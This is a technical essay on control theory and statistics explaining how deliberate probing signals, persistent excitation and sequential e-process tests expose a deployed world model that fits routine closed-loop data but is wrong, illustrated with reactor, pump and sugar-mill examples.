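# Deliberate probing actions that keep a deployed world model falsifiable

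## Why ordinary operation may not reveal a false model

Many machines act on a world model, a description of their surroundings that predicts what follows from each action they can take. The model can be written, like a heating controller's rule for how quickly a room warms when a valve opens, or learned, like a neural network that a robot may use to predict where objects will end up as it plans its movements. Probing actions are small, deliberate departures from a system's ordinary behaviour, made to expose a false world model.

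Ordinary operation exposes many of a model's errors without deliberate probes, because the system can compare its predictions with what then happens. But the system collects most of its data in situations that its own habits produce, and a model can predict those situations perfectly while being badly wrong about actions the system has not tried lately.

The usual check on a model is its prediction error, the gap between the predicted and the observed outcome. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of learned models, warns that nobody can infer safety from predictive accuracy alone, because a wrong forecast can make an unsafe action look acceptable. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng et al., 2026) notes that a robot's model may generate plausible futures without capturing how the robot's actions change them. Formal verification also depends on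 the model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes AI systems that carry a quantitative safety guarantee, and defines that guarantee with respect to a world model. If the model is false, a valid proof may not hold in the real world.

The problem comes from feedback. Engineers say that a system runs in closed loop when it chooses each action based on its latest observation, so its data depend on its own policy (its rule for choosing actions). In open loop, an experimenter sets the inputs freely. Most closed-loop data probably come from normal operation with a controller switched on, according to Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), which lists production plants, transport, heating and water supply among the cases. Switching the controller off for a cleaner experiment is often not possible. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson,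 Ljung and Söderström, 1976) cites security and production as reasons, and adds that feedback may be inherent in economic and biological systems.

### A false model with perfect predictions

Let x(t) be the deviation of some quantity from its target at step t, say the temperature of a chemical reactor, and let u(t) be the adjustment that a controller makes. The system follows

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + e(t)

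Here a is the fraction of a deviation that carries over to the next step if the controller does nothing, b is the strength of the controller's effect, and e(t) is independent random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The controller counteracts each deviation in proportion to its size, with u(t) = −0.9 x(t).

When the engineers deployed the system they measured a = 0.75 and b = 0.5, and the world model still contains those values. The plant, as engineers call the thing under control, has since changed to a = 1.2 and b = 1. Putting the controller's rule into the equation gives a carry-over of 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.3 for the model, and of 1.2 − 1 × 0.9 = 0.3 for the plant. In both cases

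x(t+1) = 0.3 x(t) + e(t)

The two descriptions therefore assign the same probability to every possible record of ordinary operation, so a year of data can't distinguish them any better than a day of data can. The change also left no trace on the day it happened, because the carry-over was 0.3 both before and after.

The two descriptions part company as soon as someone alters the controller.

| Controller | Model's prediction for x(t+1) | Plant's average x(t+1) |
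|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, u = −0.9x | 0.30x | 0.30x |
| Switched off, u = 0 | 0.75x | 1.20x |
| Stronger, u = −1.5x | 0 | −0.30x |
| Much stronger, u = −2.5x | −0.50x | −1.30x |

Suppose a sensor fails and the controller drops out while the deviation is 10. The model predicts that the deviation will decay to about 0.6 in ten steps, but in the plant it grows by 20% a step and reaches about 62 on average. The model is also wrong about the much stronger controller. It predicts that deviations will halve at each step, but in the plant they alternate in sign and grow by 30% a step.

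Ordinary data cannot distinguish these two pairs of numbers from many others. If b rises by any amount and a rises by 0.9 times that amount, the carry-over stays at 0.3, so a whole line of models fits equally well. Gustavsson and colleagues published this ambiguity in general form and noted that knowing the controller's setting does not remove it. Knowing a from some other source would, since b then follows. Pelckmans (2010) teaches the same example in *System Identification, Lecture 8*. *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2018) gives the matching result for systems with many variables: under a fixed linear feedback, one can learn at most the combined matrix of plant and controller, not its separate parts. Better statistics will not help either. An analyst who has chosen a poor model structure or fitting method can try another on the same data, but Gustavsson and colleagues observe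 that if the experimental conditions were at fault, the whole experiment has to be repeated.

Physical drift can go unnoticed for a long time even if the plant does not land exactly on the line that hides it. If b had settled at 0.98 instead of 1, the carry-over would be 0.318, and the difference from 0.3 would take about 25,000 steps to reach three standard errors. A large change in an arbitrary direction would show up quickly. The more important case is a system that keeps refitting its model to incoming data. Refitting moves the estimate onto the line, because the prediction errors are smallest there, and nothing in the data then moves it along the line towards the truth.

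A controller chosen using a false model can produce data that agree with that model. Suppose a designer wants to minimise the average of x² + 0.215u², a common way to balance deviation against effort. For the false model, the best controller is then u = −0.9x. A self-tuning system with the false estimate would keep choosing this controller, and its data would keep agreeing with the estimate. Theorists have known about this problem for decades. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) recounts a 1985 result by Becker and colleagues that, for a standard class of linear systems, parameter estimates can converge to false values with positive probability. It also describes an earlier example by Borkar and Varaiya for Markov chains.

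### Fit, refutation and consequence

People who call a model "validated" may mean that it fits the data, that the data could have refuted it, or that any undetected error would not matter. The fit depends on the size and pattern of the prediction errors, and in the example it is perfect. The data could have refuted the model only if they arose in a way that would make a wrong model's prediction errors look different. A model error along the hidden line would not change them. Whether an undetected error matters depends on how people will use the model. The error in the example is nearly harmless while the controller stays at 0.9. With the cost just described, the best setting for the true plant is about 1.03, and moving to it would reduce the cost by only 2%. If the controller drops out, the loss has no limit.

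A model is falsifiable in operation when the data being collected would eventually contradict it if it were wrong in a way that matters. Fitting the current data does not make a model falsifiable in this sense. Falsifiability also depends on how the system runs, so retuning the controller can make the same model falsifiable or stop it from being so. Bitmead (2025), in *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control*, takes a similar idea from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a serious test puts a hypothesis under new stress rather than merely repeating an old experiment.

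Bitmead also describes a sugar mill in Queensland where a false belief survived years of routine operation. Engineers believed that narrowing the flap below the feed chute would reduce the torque on the rollers, and one of the mill's two controllers was designed around that belief. The controllers worked adequately for many years. When a team added test signals to the controls in the 1990s, the fitted models repeatedly showed the flap having almost no effect on the torque. To convince the engineers, the team removed the feedback and moved the flap in a single step. The torque did not respond appreciably, and after about eight minutes the team restored the feedback because the chute was nearly full.

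The old controllers had regulated the chute level indirectly. When the level rose, the mill sped up, the higher speed lowered the torque, and the torque controller opened the flap, which drained the chute. The action was correct, though late, and the engineers had no strong reason from the routine record to doubt their explanation of it.

### Adding a probe

The remedy in the two-parameter example is to make u vary for some reason other than x. The controller can apply u(t) = −0.9 x(t) + d(t), where d(t) is random and independent of the noise. A signal added to the ordinary action to gain information is called a probing signal, dither or excitation. The model then predicts 0.3 x(t) + 0.5 d(t) for x(t+1), whereas the plant's average response is 0.3 x(t) + d(t), so the two now differ by 0.5 d(t).

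If d is set by a coin flip to +0.5 or −0.5, the difference is a quarter of a unit and the noise has a standard deviation of one, so a single step is inconclusive. Because the analyst knows the direction of each push, averaging over many steps can reduce the noise while preserving the difference. Evidence accumulates faster with larger pushes.

Changing the controller's setting for a while would also work. Pelckmans shows that two different settings are enough to determine both parameters. With a setting of 0.9, the data give a − 0.9b = 0.3, and with 1.5 they give a − 1.5b = −0.3. Subtracting one equation from the other gives b = 1, and then a = 1.2.

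### Deciding when the evidence is enough

Someone still has to decide when a run of errors refutes the model. A conventional significance test assumes a sample size fixed in advance. An operator who reruns it every hour at the 5% level, on all the data so far, will eventually raise a false alarm about a correct model. The operator can instead use an e-process, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis, and check it at any time without inflating the false-alarm rate.

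It can be pictured as a gambler's purse. The gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each observation, bets against the model at odds that would be fair, or worse than fair, if the model were true. If the model is true, no betting scheme makes money on average, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the purse ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An operator who wants at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system therefore sets the alarm to go off when the purse reaches 100. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan, 2026) sets out this rule and proves that it still holds when an experimenter picks each action based on earlier results. The proof is for repeated independent draws, but it relies on each bet being fair or worse given the past, and a bet in the reactor example can meet that condition too.

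If the gambler bets on the rival pair a = 1.2, b = 1, each observation multiplies the purse by its probability density under the rival divided by its density under the model. With x = 2 and d = 1, the model predicts 1.1 and the rival 1.6. An observation of 1.8 multiplies the purse by 1.25, and an observation of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.80. Without the probe, both predict 0.6, so the factor is exactly 1 for any observation and the purse stays at one unit forever. A silent alarm can therefore mean either that the model is sound or that its predictions never differed from the rival's, and an operator needs the record of probing to know which.

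### What probing costs

A probe disturbs the quantity that the controller is meant to keep steady. In the example, the coin-flip signal raises the variance of x in the plant by 25%, from 1.10 to 1.37. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (Hu, Zachariah and colleagues, 2025) treats this disturbance of the output as the harm done by the experiment, and designs probing signals that keep it within limits set by the user. The sugar-mill team used test signals of 30% of full scale on the mill's speed and 20% on the flap. Even so, Bitmead reports that the first model, fitted while the slow old controllers were running, proved poor when a faster controller took over, and the team had to repeat the experiment.

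Probing also adds wear, since a valve that moves at every step ages sooner than one that moves only when necessary. Near a physical limit, a probe can also be dangerous, and the engineer may have only the suspect model to use in choosing its size. For example, the false model predicts that the coin-flip signal would raise the variance by about 6%, a quarter of the true increase.

Hu and colleagues prove that ordinary data is enough to identify a standard class of linear models, without a probe, if the controller has enough internal dynamics or delay relative to the plant. The plain proportional controller in the reactor example does not meet this condition.

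## Persistent excitation: when data from a running system are rich enough

A random push was enough to show that the reactor model, which had two unknown parameters, was false. A model with more unknowns needs more variety in its input, because a regular signal can leave some combinations of parameters untested. Engineers measure this variety by the order of persistent excitation.

### The order of a signal

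Stack the last n inputs in a vector v(t) = (u(t−1), …, u(t−n)). The signal u is persistently exciting of order n if the matrix

R = E[v(t) v(t)ᵀ]

is positive definite, where E stands for the long-run average. For any weights c₁, …, cₙ, the number cᵀRc is the average of (c₁u(t−1) + … + cₙu(t−n))². Order n therefore means that no weighted sum of n successive inputs stays at zero, unless all the weights are zero.

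A constant signal fails this test at n = 2, because u(t−1) − u(t−2) is always zero. Its order is 1, and KTH's lecture slides *Fundamental Properties* give the same order for a step input. UC Berkeley's *Parameter Convergence* (2016) gives a sinusoid order 2. For example, if a sinusoid repeats every six steps, each value equals the previous value minus the one before that, so a third successive input adds no new information. White noise, whose values are uncorrelated with each other, has no such relation and is persistently exciting of every order.

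| Input | Relation between successive values | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | u(t) = u(t−1) | 1 |
| Sinusoid with a period of six steps | u(t) = u(t−1) − u(t−2) | 2 |
| Sum of k sinusoids at different frequencies | The last 2k values determine the next | 2k |
| White noise | None | Every order |

To see why the order matters, suppose a flow depends on the last three settings of a pump, with y(t) = b₁u(t−1) + b₂u(t−2) + b₃u(t−3). An engineer who tests the pump with the six-step sinusoid cannot distinguish the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) from (1.5, −0.7, 1.1), because they differ by (1, −1, 1) and u(t−1) − u(t−2) + u(t−3) is always zero for this input. If the operator later holds the pump at a constant setting of 1, the first model predicts a flow of 0.9 and the second predicts 1.9. As a general rule for open-loop experiments, the order of excitation should be at least the number of parameters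 to estimate, according to MIT OpenCourseWare.

### Excitation in every window

In a running system, the unknown parameters multiply measurements as well as inputs. Engineers call the vector of these quantities the regressor. In the reactor it is φ(t) = (x(t), u(t)), because a multiplies x and b multiplies u. In continuous time, a regressor is persistently exciting if there are positive numbers α, β and T such that

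αI ≤ ∫ φ(s) φ(s)ᵀ ds ≤ βI

for the integral over every window from t to t + T, where I is the identity matrix. In discrete time a sum replaces the integral. The lower bound guarantees a minimum of information about every combination of parameters in every window. The upper bound only keeps the signal finite, and Mareels and Gevers (1988), in *Persistency of Excitation Criteria for Time-Varying Systems*, get it by assuming from the start that φ is bounded.

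Under the reactor's ordinary controller, 0.9x + u is zero at every step, so the lower bound fails in the direction of the hidden line, (0.9, 1). The coin-flip probe makes 0.9x + u equal to d, whose square is always 0.25, so the bound holds. With noise of variance 1, the estimate of b has a standard error of about 2/√N after N steps of probing. The gap between the model's value of 0.5 and the plant's value of 1 reaches three standard errors after about 144 steps. Halving the push to 0.25 increases this to about 576 steps. Both probes are persistently exciting, but how quickly they reveal an error also depends on the size of α.

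*On Sufficient Richness for Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (Borghesi, Baroncini et al., 2025) distinguishes persistent excitation, which must hold in every window for as long as the system runs, from a condition on a single finite record. If engineers excite a plant thoroughly when they commission it and never again, the commissioning record is rich enough, but the plant is not persistently excited, and later errors in the model could remain hidden.

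Borghesi and colleagues also consider a stable linear system with one input and n state variables (the numbers that summarise its past), all of which the input can influence. They show that the regressor of state and input is persistently exciting exactly when the input is persistently exciting of order n + 1. An input that works for one such system therefore works for every other with the same number of state variables. This is no longer true with several inputs. In one simulation of a system with seven state variables and three inputs, five sinusoids shared among the inputs excited all ten directions of the regressor. The stacked inputs spanned only ten directions, whereas the general guarantee requires 24. An engineer who doesn't know the system can't count on ten being enough.

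### When a feedback loop needs no probe

Noise also moves the output, and a controller passes that movement on to the input. Hu and colleagues work out when this is enough for ARMAX models, in which the output depends on n_a past outputs, n_b past inputs and n_c past noise values, and each input takes n_d extra steps to have an effect. The controller uses the current output, the last n_ℓ outputs and its own last n_m inputs. They define

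n_p = min(n_c, max(n_a + n_m, n_b + n_ℓ + n_d))

γ = n_p + min(n_a − n_ℓ − n_d, n_b − n_m)

and prove that if γ < 0, the data are informative without any probe, even at a constant set-point. Any two different models in the class then give different predictions on them. The proof assumes that the loop is stable and that neither the model nor the controller contains factors that cancel.

Under the reactor's proportional controller, a mistake about a can cancel a mistake about b, because u(t) is just a multiple of x(t). Suppose the controller instead uses the reading from two steps earlier, with u(t) = −0.4x(t−2). The plant's average response is then 1.2x(t) − 0.4x(t−2), while the false model predicts 0.75x(t) − 0.2x(t−2). A mistake about b now changes the weight on x(t−2), and the model has no other term in x(t−2) to cancel it. Adding memory to the controller or delay to the loop tends to separate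 the two kinds of mistake in this way. γ is −1 for the delayed controller and 1 for the proportional one.

Hu and colleagues prove that when γ is zero or more, a bounded probe with discrete values makes the data informative if its order of persistent excitation is greater than γ. The reactor requires order 2, which the coin flip satisfies. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Even a constant push would separate a from b in the reactor, because it keeps 0.9x + u away from zero, but the engineer could then mistake a leak or a sensor offset for the effect of the push.

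### Limiting the disturbance

The probe that Hu and colleagues designed to limit the disturbance adapts as the system runs. At each step, their algorithm refits the model, predicts how far earlier probes will still move the output, and calculates the range of new pushes that would keep the total disturbance within the user's limits. It then picks the push in that range that most reduces uncertainty in the parameters. Because the information gain is a convex quadratic function of the push, the best choice is always at one end of the range, and a short formula determines which end. As long as noise keeps both ends reasonably likely to be chosen, the resulting signal is persistently exciting of every order.

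They tested the design in simulation, first on a third-order system under a proportional-integral controller, which reacts to both current and accumulated error. The set-point was 1 and γ was 3, so their theorem requires a probe of order 4 or more. Without a probe, the estimates converged very slowly over 100 runs, if at all. A pseudorandom binary signal, which switches between two values in a noise-like pattern, gave the fastest convergence but often moved the output by more than 25% of the set-point. The adaptive probe eventually reached a similar error in the plant's frequency response with a much smaller disturbance. Looser limits on the output sped up convergence. The output exceeded the limits at the start, by more when they were tight, because the algorithm calculates the disturbance from a model it is still learning.

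In a second system, an extra delay of three steps lowered γ to −1, and the estimates converged without a probe, as the theorem predicts. They converged much faster when Hu and colleagues allowed a disturbance of just 2% of the set-point. Informative data may therefore still take too long to collect. Both plants were linear and had the same form as the fitted models, so the results do not show how the design performs when the model's form is wrong.

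### One record in place of a model

A sufficiently rich record can also replace a fitted model. Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues (2005), in *A note on persistency of excitation*, consider a noise-free linear system with n state variables, all of which the input can steer. A finite input record with m channels is persistently exciting of order k if the matrix whose columns are the overlapping windows of k successive inputs has full rank, mk. If the input in a single recorded run is persistently exciting of order L + n, every run of length L that the system could produce is a weighted sum of the overlapping windows of length L from that recorded run. Control theorists call this result Willems' fundamental lemma.

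For example, suppose the record of the reactor without noise contains two steps. In the first, x = 1 and u = 1 lead to 2.2, and in the second, x = 2.2 and u = 0 lead to 2.64. An engineer wants to predict the next state from x = 5 and u = −4.5. Adding −4.5 times the first step to about 4.32 times the second reproduces that state and input, and the same weights applied to the outcomes give 1.5. This is exactly the plant's next state, and the engineer found it without estimating a or b.

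The order L + n is higher than the window length alone would suggest, which Willems and colleagues call somewhat surprising. The extra n is needed because the windows must also cover every state from which a run can start. For the reactor, their bound on the record length needed to identify a system is still only five exact samples.

The method fails on data recorded under ordinary feedback. *Informativity Conditions for Multiple Signals* (Cao and Wang, 2025) shows that if the input is a fixed multiple of the state, the record can't reach the required rank, however long it is. Every step recorded during the reactor's ordinary operation is a multiple of x = 1, u = −0.9. No weighted sum of such steps matches x = 10 and u = 0, so the method gives the engineer no prediction for a controller dropout, whereas a fitted model would have given one that could have been wrong.

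Cao and Wang also prove that several short runs can jointly meet the condition even when none does alone, which helps where a long experiment would wear out a robot or endanger a reactor. But the lemma assumes exact data from a linear system that does not change. If the plant drifts after the recording, the stored windows no longer describe it correctly, just as an outdated pair of parameters would not, and only fresh excitation will reveal the drift.

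### Drift and bursts when excitation fades

An adaptive controller keeps refitting its model and uses the latest estimate to choose its actions. When it works well, the output hardly moves, so the new data contain little information. Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) examined several well-known identification algorithms and found that a system's variables can burst and then subside. According to Espana and Praly (1993), Anderson suggested that, in systems with random disturbances, these bursts are caused by reference signals that are not persistently exciting.

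One unknown parameter is enough to show the basic mechanism. Suppose the plant follows x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + 0.1, where the final 0.1 is a constant disturbance that the model leaves out. The controller holds an estimate â of the coefficient 1.2 and applies u(t) = −âx(t), so the model always predicts a deviation of zero and the prediction error is x(t+1). After each step, a simple gradient rule adds 0.1 × x(t) × x(t+1) to â, where 0.1 is the step size and x(t) is the regressor.

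The estimate starts at the correct value of 1.2. The disturbance holds x near 0.1, so each correction is tiny and positive, and â creeps upwards. Meanwhile x shrinks towards 0.05, so an operator would think control was improving. After about 2,300 steps, â reaches 2.2. The true carry-over, 1.2 − â, then falls below −1, and any small perturbation starts swings that alternate in sign and grow. Successive deviations now have opposite signs, so the corrections turn negative and become much larger. They pull â back until the loop is stable, the swings die out, and â starts to creep upwards again.

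A probe can stop the drift if it is strong enough relative to the disturbance. If the controller adds a coin-flip push of ±0.5 and the model accounts for it, â settles at about 1.24 on average. With a push of ±0.1, the same size as the disturbance, â settles at about 1.61.

A different estimation algorithm would not necessarily avoid the problem. *Bursting scenaria in adaptive algorithms* (1997) constructs a burst for a wide class of estimators that lack sufficient excitation, and derives a lower bound on how badly they can perform in the worst case. Omitting part of the plant's own dynamics, rather than a disturbance, can also cause trouble. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) note that small time constants missing from the model can cause several kinds of instability. They also describe a slow instability that appears as drift in the adapted parameters and has no counterpart in feedback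 systems with fixed parameters.

*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* groups the remedies engineers developed in the 1980s into two kinds. Some kept the original update rule and relied on persistently exciting command signals. Others changed the rule so that disturbances could no longer destabilise it. Changing the rule can prevent a burst, but it adds no information about the plant, so the model may stay wrong while the system remains stable.

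### Rich enough for which model?

The order of a signal is the number of parameters it can determine in a linear model, but it doesn't measure whether the signal can reveal effects outside that model. Suppose an actuator's true effect is 1.1u − 0.4u³ and an engineer tests it with random pushes of +0.5 and −0.5. This signal is persistently exciting of every order. At both levels, however, the effect is exactly u, so a linear model with a coefficient of 1 fits perfectly. At u = 2, that model predicts an effect of 2, but the true effect is −1. No amount of data at the two tested levels would reveal the curve. The engineer would have to add a third level where a rival model, such as a cubic, predicts a different effect from the linear one.

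The obvious way to extend persistent excitation to nonlinear models is to compare predictions directly. *Adaptation and Parameter Estimation in Systems with Unstable Target Dynamics* defines nonlinear persistent excitation as requiring any two sets of parameter values to give different predictions at some moment in every window of a fixed length. The difference must be at least an amount that depends on the distance between the two sets. This definition is close to what an operator wants, but it is hard to design a probe from it. *Decentralized Adaptive Control for Collaborative Manipulation of Rigid Bodies* (2020) notes that simple conditions on the reference signal guarantee persistent excitation for linear systems that do not change over time, but that no such conditions are known for nonlinear systems. In practice, engineers use signals with many frequencies and hope they are varied enough.

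The same work on robots that carry an object together describes another gap, which arises because many combinations of individual forces produce the same total force on the object. A reference signal that would identify the parameters of a single robot therefore guarantees only that the average of the robots' parameter errors goes to zero. Individual errors can remain and offset one another, however varied the motion is.

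A probe can also miss dynamics that are too fast or too slow for it. Ten slow sinusoids have order 20, which is plenty for a small linear model, but they could fail to reveal that the model omits a valve's lag with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. The lag changes the amplitude of a ten-second oscillation by about 0.002%, which measurement noise would normally hide. At 16 cycles per second, it reduces the amplitude by about 30% and delays the response by an eighth of a cycle, which can be enough to destabilise a fast controller. Limits on the disturbance a probe causes can also narrow its frequency range. In simulations by Hu and colleagues, tighter limits reduced the probe's power and shifted it towards frequencies at which the output responds weakly.

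Some systems need infinitely many state variables. Describing the temperature along a metal rod, for instance, requires a value at every point. *Data-Driven Control in Infinite-Dimensional Spaces* (López-Montero, 2026) proves that excitation of infinite order is necessary for an input to be informative in every such system, but not sufficient. The counterexample has infinitely many modes, which decay at rates 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an input made of the same decaying exponentials. Examining the input alone would not reveal a problem, because it is persistently exciting of infinite order. But at every moment it equals a fixed weighted sum of the modes, so the data are indistinguishable from those of a plant under fixed feedback, as in the reactor, even though there is no controller.

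The counterexample needs an input tailored to the starting state, which is unlikely to occur by chance in an ordinary plant. For systems that behave like heat flow, López-Montero also offers a remedy, which is to use an input that sums infinitely many sinusoids whose frequencies approach a limit, such as 1 + 1/2, 1 + 1/3, 1 + 1/4 and so on. If the input can steer the system arbitrarily close to any state, the resulting data are informative in theory. In any real record, though, the information about successive directions of the state shrinks towards zero. In numerical tests, López-Montero counts a direction as resolved only if its weight in the data exceeds one ten-billionth of the largest weight. A record supports no conclusions about the directions it leaves unresolved.

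## Choosing probes that separate the model from its rivals

Estimating every parameter of a system takes richer data than showing that a model of it is false. To refute a model, an engineer needs only one action whose outcome the model predicts wrongly. A constant setting can't determine the three weights of the pump in the previous section. But if the model predicts a flow of 0.9 at that setting and the pump delivers 1.9, the engineer knows that the model is false, though not which weights are right.

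A discriminating probe is an action for which the model and a stated rival predict different outcomes. The rival can differ from the model in structure, not just in parameter values. Cheong and Manchester (2013) note in *Input Design for Model Discrimination and Fault Detection via Convex Relaxation* that a finite list of models can include different orders and structures, and that such lists suit fault detection, where engineers often know how each component tends to fail.

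### How fast a probe produces evidence

The evidence rate of an action u is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the outcomes that really follow from u and those that the model predicts:

D(u) = E[log(p(y | u) / m(y | u))]

Here p is the true probability density of the outcome y, m is the model's density, and E is the average over outcomes drawn from p. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats.

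The evidence rate is also the average growth per step in the logarithm of an e-process (the gambler's purse from the first section) that bets according to the true distribution of outcomes. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026) explains that no other bet grows faster on average when the model assigns a single distribution to the outcome. If the operator accepts a false-alarm probability of α, the average wait for an alarm is roughly log(1/α) divided by the evidence rate D, and the approximation improves as α shrinks.

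In the reactor the noise has variance 1, so D is half the squared difference between the two average predictions. Under the ordinary controller, the model (a = 0.75, b = 0.5) and the plant (a = 1.2, b = 1) give the same average prediction, so D is zero. A push d makes the predictions differ by 0.5d at any temperature, so D is 0.125d². Random pushes of +0.2 or −0.2 thus yield 0.005 nats a step. A threshold of 1,000 for the purse limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.1%. Reaching it takes log(1,000), or about 6.9 nats, which is about 1,380 steps at this rate.

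| Size of push | Evidence per step (nats) | Average wait (steps) | Rise in the variance of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00125 | 5,530 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 1,380 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.03125 | 220 | 25% |

Halving the push quadruples the wait but doesn't reduce the total disturbance, because the rise in variance multiplied by the wait is the same in every row. A gentle probe spreads the same disturbance over a longer period, during which the reactor runs on a false model. The waits are averages, and with pushes of 0.2 the wait has a standard deviation of about 740 steps.

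The best moment to probe depends on the state. If the operator switches the controller off for one step while the deviation is 2, the model predicts 1.5 and the plant's average response is 2.4. That step yields about 0.4 nats of evidence, as much as 81 steps of gentle pushes. At a deviation of 0.5, the same step would yield only 0.025 nats.

These figures assume that the gambler bets on the right rival. A bet on a different rival loses growth equal to the divergence between the truth and that rival. Along the hidden line of models that fit ordinary data, a bet on b = 0.75 grows at three-quarters of the best rate, while a bet on b = 0.25 shrinks the purse even though the model is false. The gambler can hedge by splitting the purse equally among, say, ten rivals. The total is always at least a tenth of what the best bet alone would have made, so if the list includes the right rival, hedging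 lowers the log of the purse by at most log(10), or 2.3 nats. Gentle pushes take about 460 extra steps to make up that loss.

If the model is true, betting on the rival a = 1.2, b = 1 lowers log wealth by 0.005 nats per step on average, so after 1,380 steps the wealth has typically shrunk to a thousandth of its starting value. Getting no alarm during that much probing is good evidence against this particular rival.

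The bet that grows wealth fastest in the long run may not be the best one for someone with a deadline. With pushes of 0.2, the e-process reaches 1,000 by step 955 in only about a third of cases. If the engineer plans from the start to take a single reading at step 955, a conventional test with the same false-alarm rate detects the error in half of cases, but the engineer can't stop that test early or continue it afterwards. Clerico and colleagues choose bets to maximise a value that depends on when the alarm comes, with a hard deadline as a special case. They prove that the gambler then needs to consider only the time and their current wealth.

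### Several rivals and Chernoff's rule

Suppose an engineer suspects either a weakened actuator or a sluggish valve. A slow probe yields 0.02 nats of evidence per step if the actuator has weakened, but none if the valve is sluggish, because a sluggish valve responds to slow probes exactly as the model predicts. A fast probe yields 0.01 nats per step if the valve is sluggish and none if the actuator is weak. Using only one of the probes would never reveal one of the faults. If the engineer uses the slow probe a third of the time and the fast one two-thirds of the time, either fault yields 0.0067 nats per step, and collecting 6.9 nats takes about 1,040 steps.

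The statistician Herman Chernoff published a general rule for such choices in 1959. According to Nitinawarat and Veeravalli (2013), in *Controlled Sensing for Sequential Multihypothesis Testing with Controlled Markovian Observations*, he treated two hypotheses, and Bessler extended the work to several in 1960. At each step the experimenter finds the hypothesis i that best fits the data so far, and then picks the next action at random, with probabilities q(u) that maximise

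min over j ≠ i of Σ q(u) Dᵢⱼ(u)

where Dᵢⱼ(u) is the evidence rate of action u against hypothesis j if i is true. The rule therefore gathers evidence against whichever competitor is hardest to rule out. The experimenter stops when the likelihood of the leading hypothesis exceeds that of every other by a chosen factor.

In the example, the rule prescribes the mixture of slow and fast probes while the original model is the leading hypothesis. If the actuator has weakened, the weak-actuator hypothesis soon becomes the leading one, and the experimenter switches to the slow probe alone because it separates that hypothesis from both alternatives.

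The rule can go wrong if a false hypothesis leads early and the action chosen on that basis can't show that it is false. Chernoff and Bessler avoided this by assuming, in effect, that every action separates every pair of hypotheses. That assumption fails for the reactor, whose ordinary action can't separate hypotheses about the hidden line. Nitinawarat and Veeravalli add forced exploration, in which the experimenter picks an action uniformly at random at steps a⁰, a¹, a² and so on, rounded up, regardless of the data. With a = 1.5, the first of these steps are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 18. They become rare enough not to affect the long-run rate of evidence, but they never stop. Nitinawarat and Veeravalli prove that, as the permitted error probability shrinks, the procedure gathers evidence as efficiently as if the experimenter had known the true hypothesis all along. Their version also allows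 actions to differ in cost and maximises evidence per unit of cost.

*Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (Noom, Soloviev and colleagues, 2024) compares a probe planned in advance with probes redesigned at each step. The simulated system oscillates and has five candidate models, three with a high resonance frequency and two with a low one. Separating the models within each group takes a probe near that group's frequency. The signal planned in advance kept to one frequency for about 100 steps before changing to the other, so the diagnosis came early or late depending on which model was true. The methods that redesigned the probe at each step changed frequency as soon as the data favoured one group. Under a limit on the probe's energy, they cut the median number of measurements needed for a diagnosis from 122 to about 55.

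Noom and colleagues also tested an older method that maximises the sum of the distances between all pairs of models. Under a different set of limits on the input, it often failed to reach a decision within 400 steps. They attribute this mainly to the method ignoring the models' current probabilities, so that it kept choosing inputs to separate models that the data had already made implausible. The sum can also be large when one pair of models is far apart and another is almost identical, a problem that Chernoff's minimum avoids.

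In another simulation, a feedback controller was running and reliable diagnosis required a probe. With probing pushes of at most 0.05 around reference values of 3 and 5, the probability of the true model was close to 1 after 400 steps.

### Finding the revealing action without a list of rivals

An engineer may have a list of actions to try but no idea what the true alternative looks like. Sandoval and colleagues model this problem as a gambler choosing among the arms of a slot machine. They test the hypothesis that every arm behaves as claimed against the alternative that at least one does not. For a world model, each arm would be an action. At each step the experimenter picks one action, places a bet and sees only that action's outcome.

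The false-alarm guarantee from the first section still holds when the experimenter moves from action to action in search of a discrepancy, because they commit to both the action and the bet before seeing the outcome. The guarantee would fail if they could look at several outcomes before deciding which one to count.

The choice of action affects how quickly an experimenter discovers that a model is false. A bet on an action that the model predicts correctly earns nothing. If only one action in ten reveals the error, an experimenter who chooses at random waits about ten times as long as one who always takes that action. Sandoval and colleagues prove that, among bets of the kind they study, no strategy has faster long-run growth than always taking the most revealing action and placing the best bet on it. This holds even if the experimenter can see the past outcomes of every action, including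 those not taken. The average wait is at least log(1/α) divided by that best growth rate.

The SPRUCE algorithm approaches this limit without knowing the best action or the best bet. It first tries every action once. Before each later step, it calculates the average growth that the best single bet would have earned on each action's past outcomes, adds an allowance for uncertainty, and takes the action with the highest total. The allowance is large for actions with few trials and rises slowly as the experiment goes on, so the algorithm eventually retries neglected actions.

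The purse must also be valid when nobody knows the best bet in advance. One option is to average over all possible bets, giving more weight to those that have done well. A quicker option is to take the log of what the best bet in hindsight would have earned and subtract a penalty. With one adjustable quantity in the bet, the penalty after n trials of an action is ½ log(n + 1) + log 2. After 1,000 trials this is about 4.1 nats, more than half of the 6.9 needed to raise an alarm when the purse reaches 1,000. Not knowing the rival therefore delays the alarm considerably when the evidence is weak.

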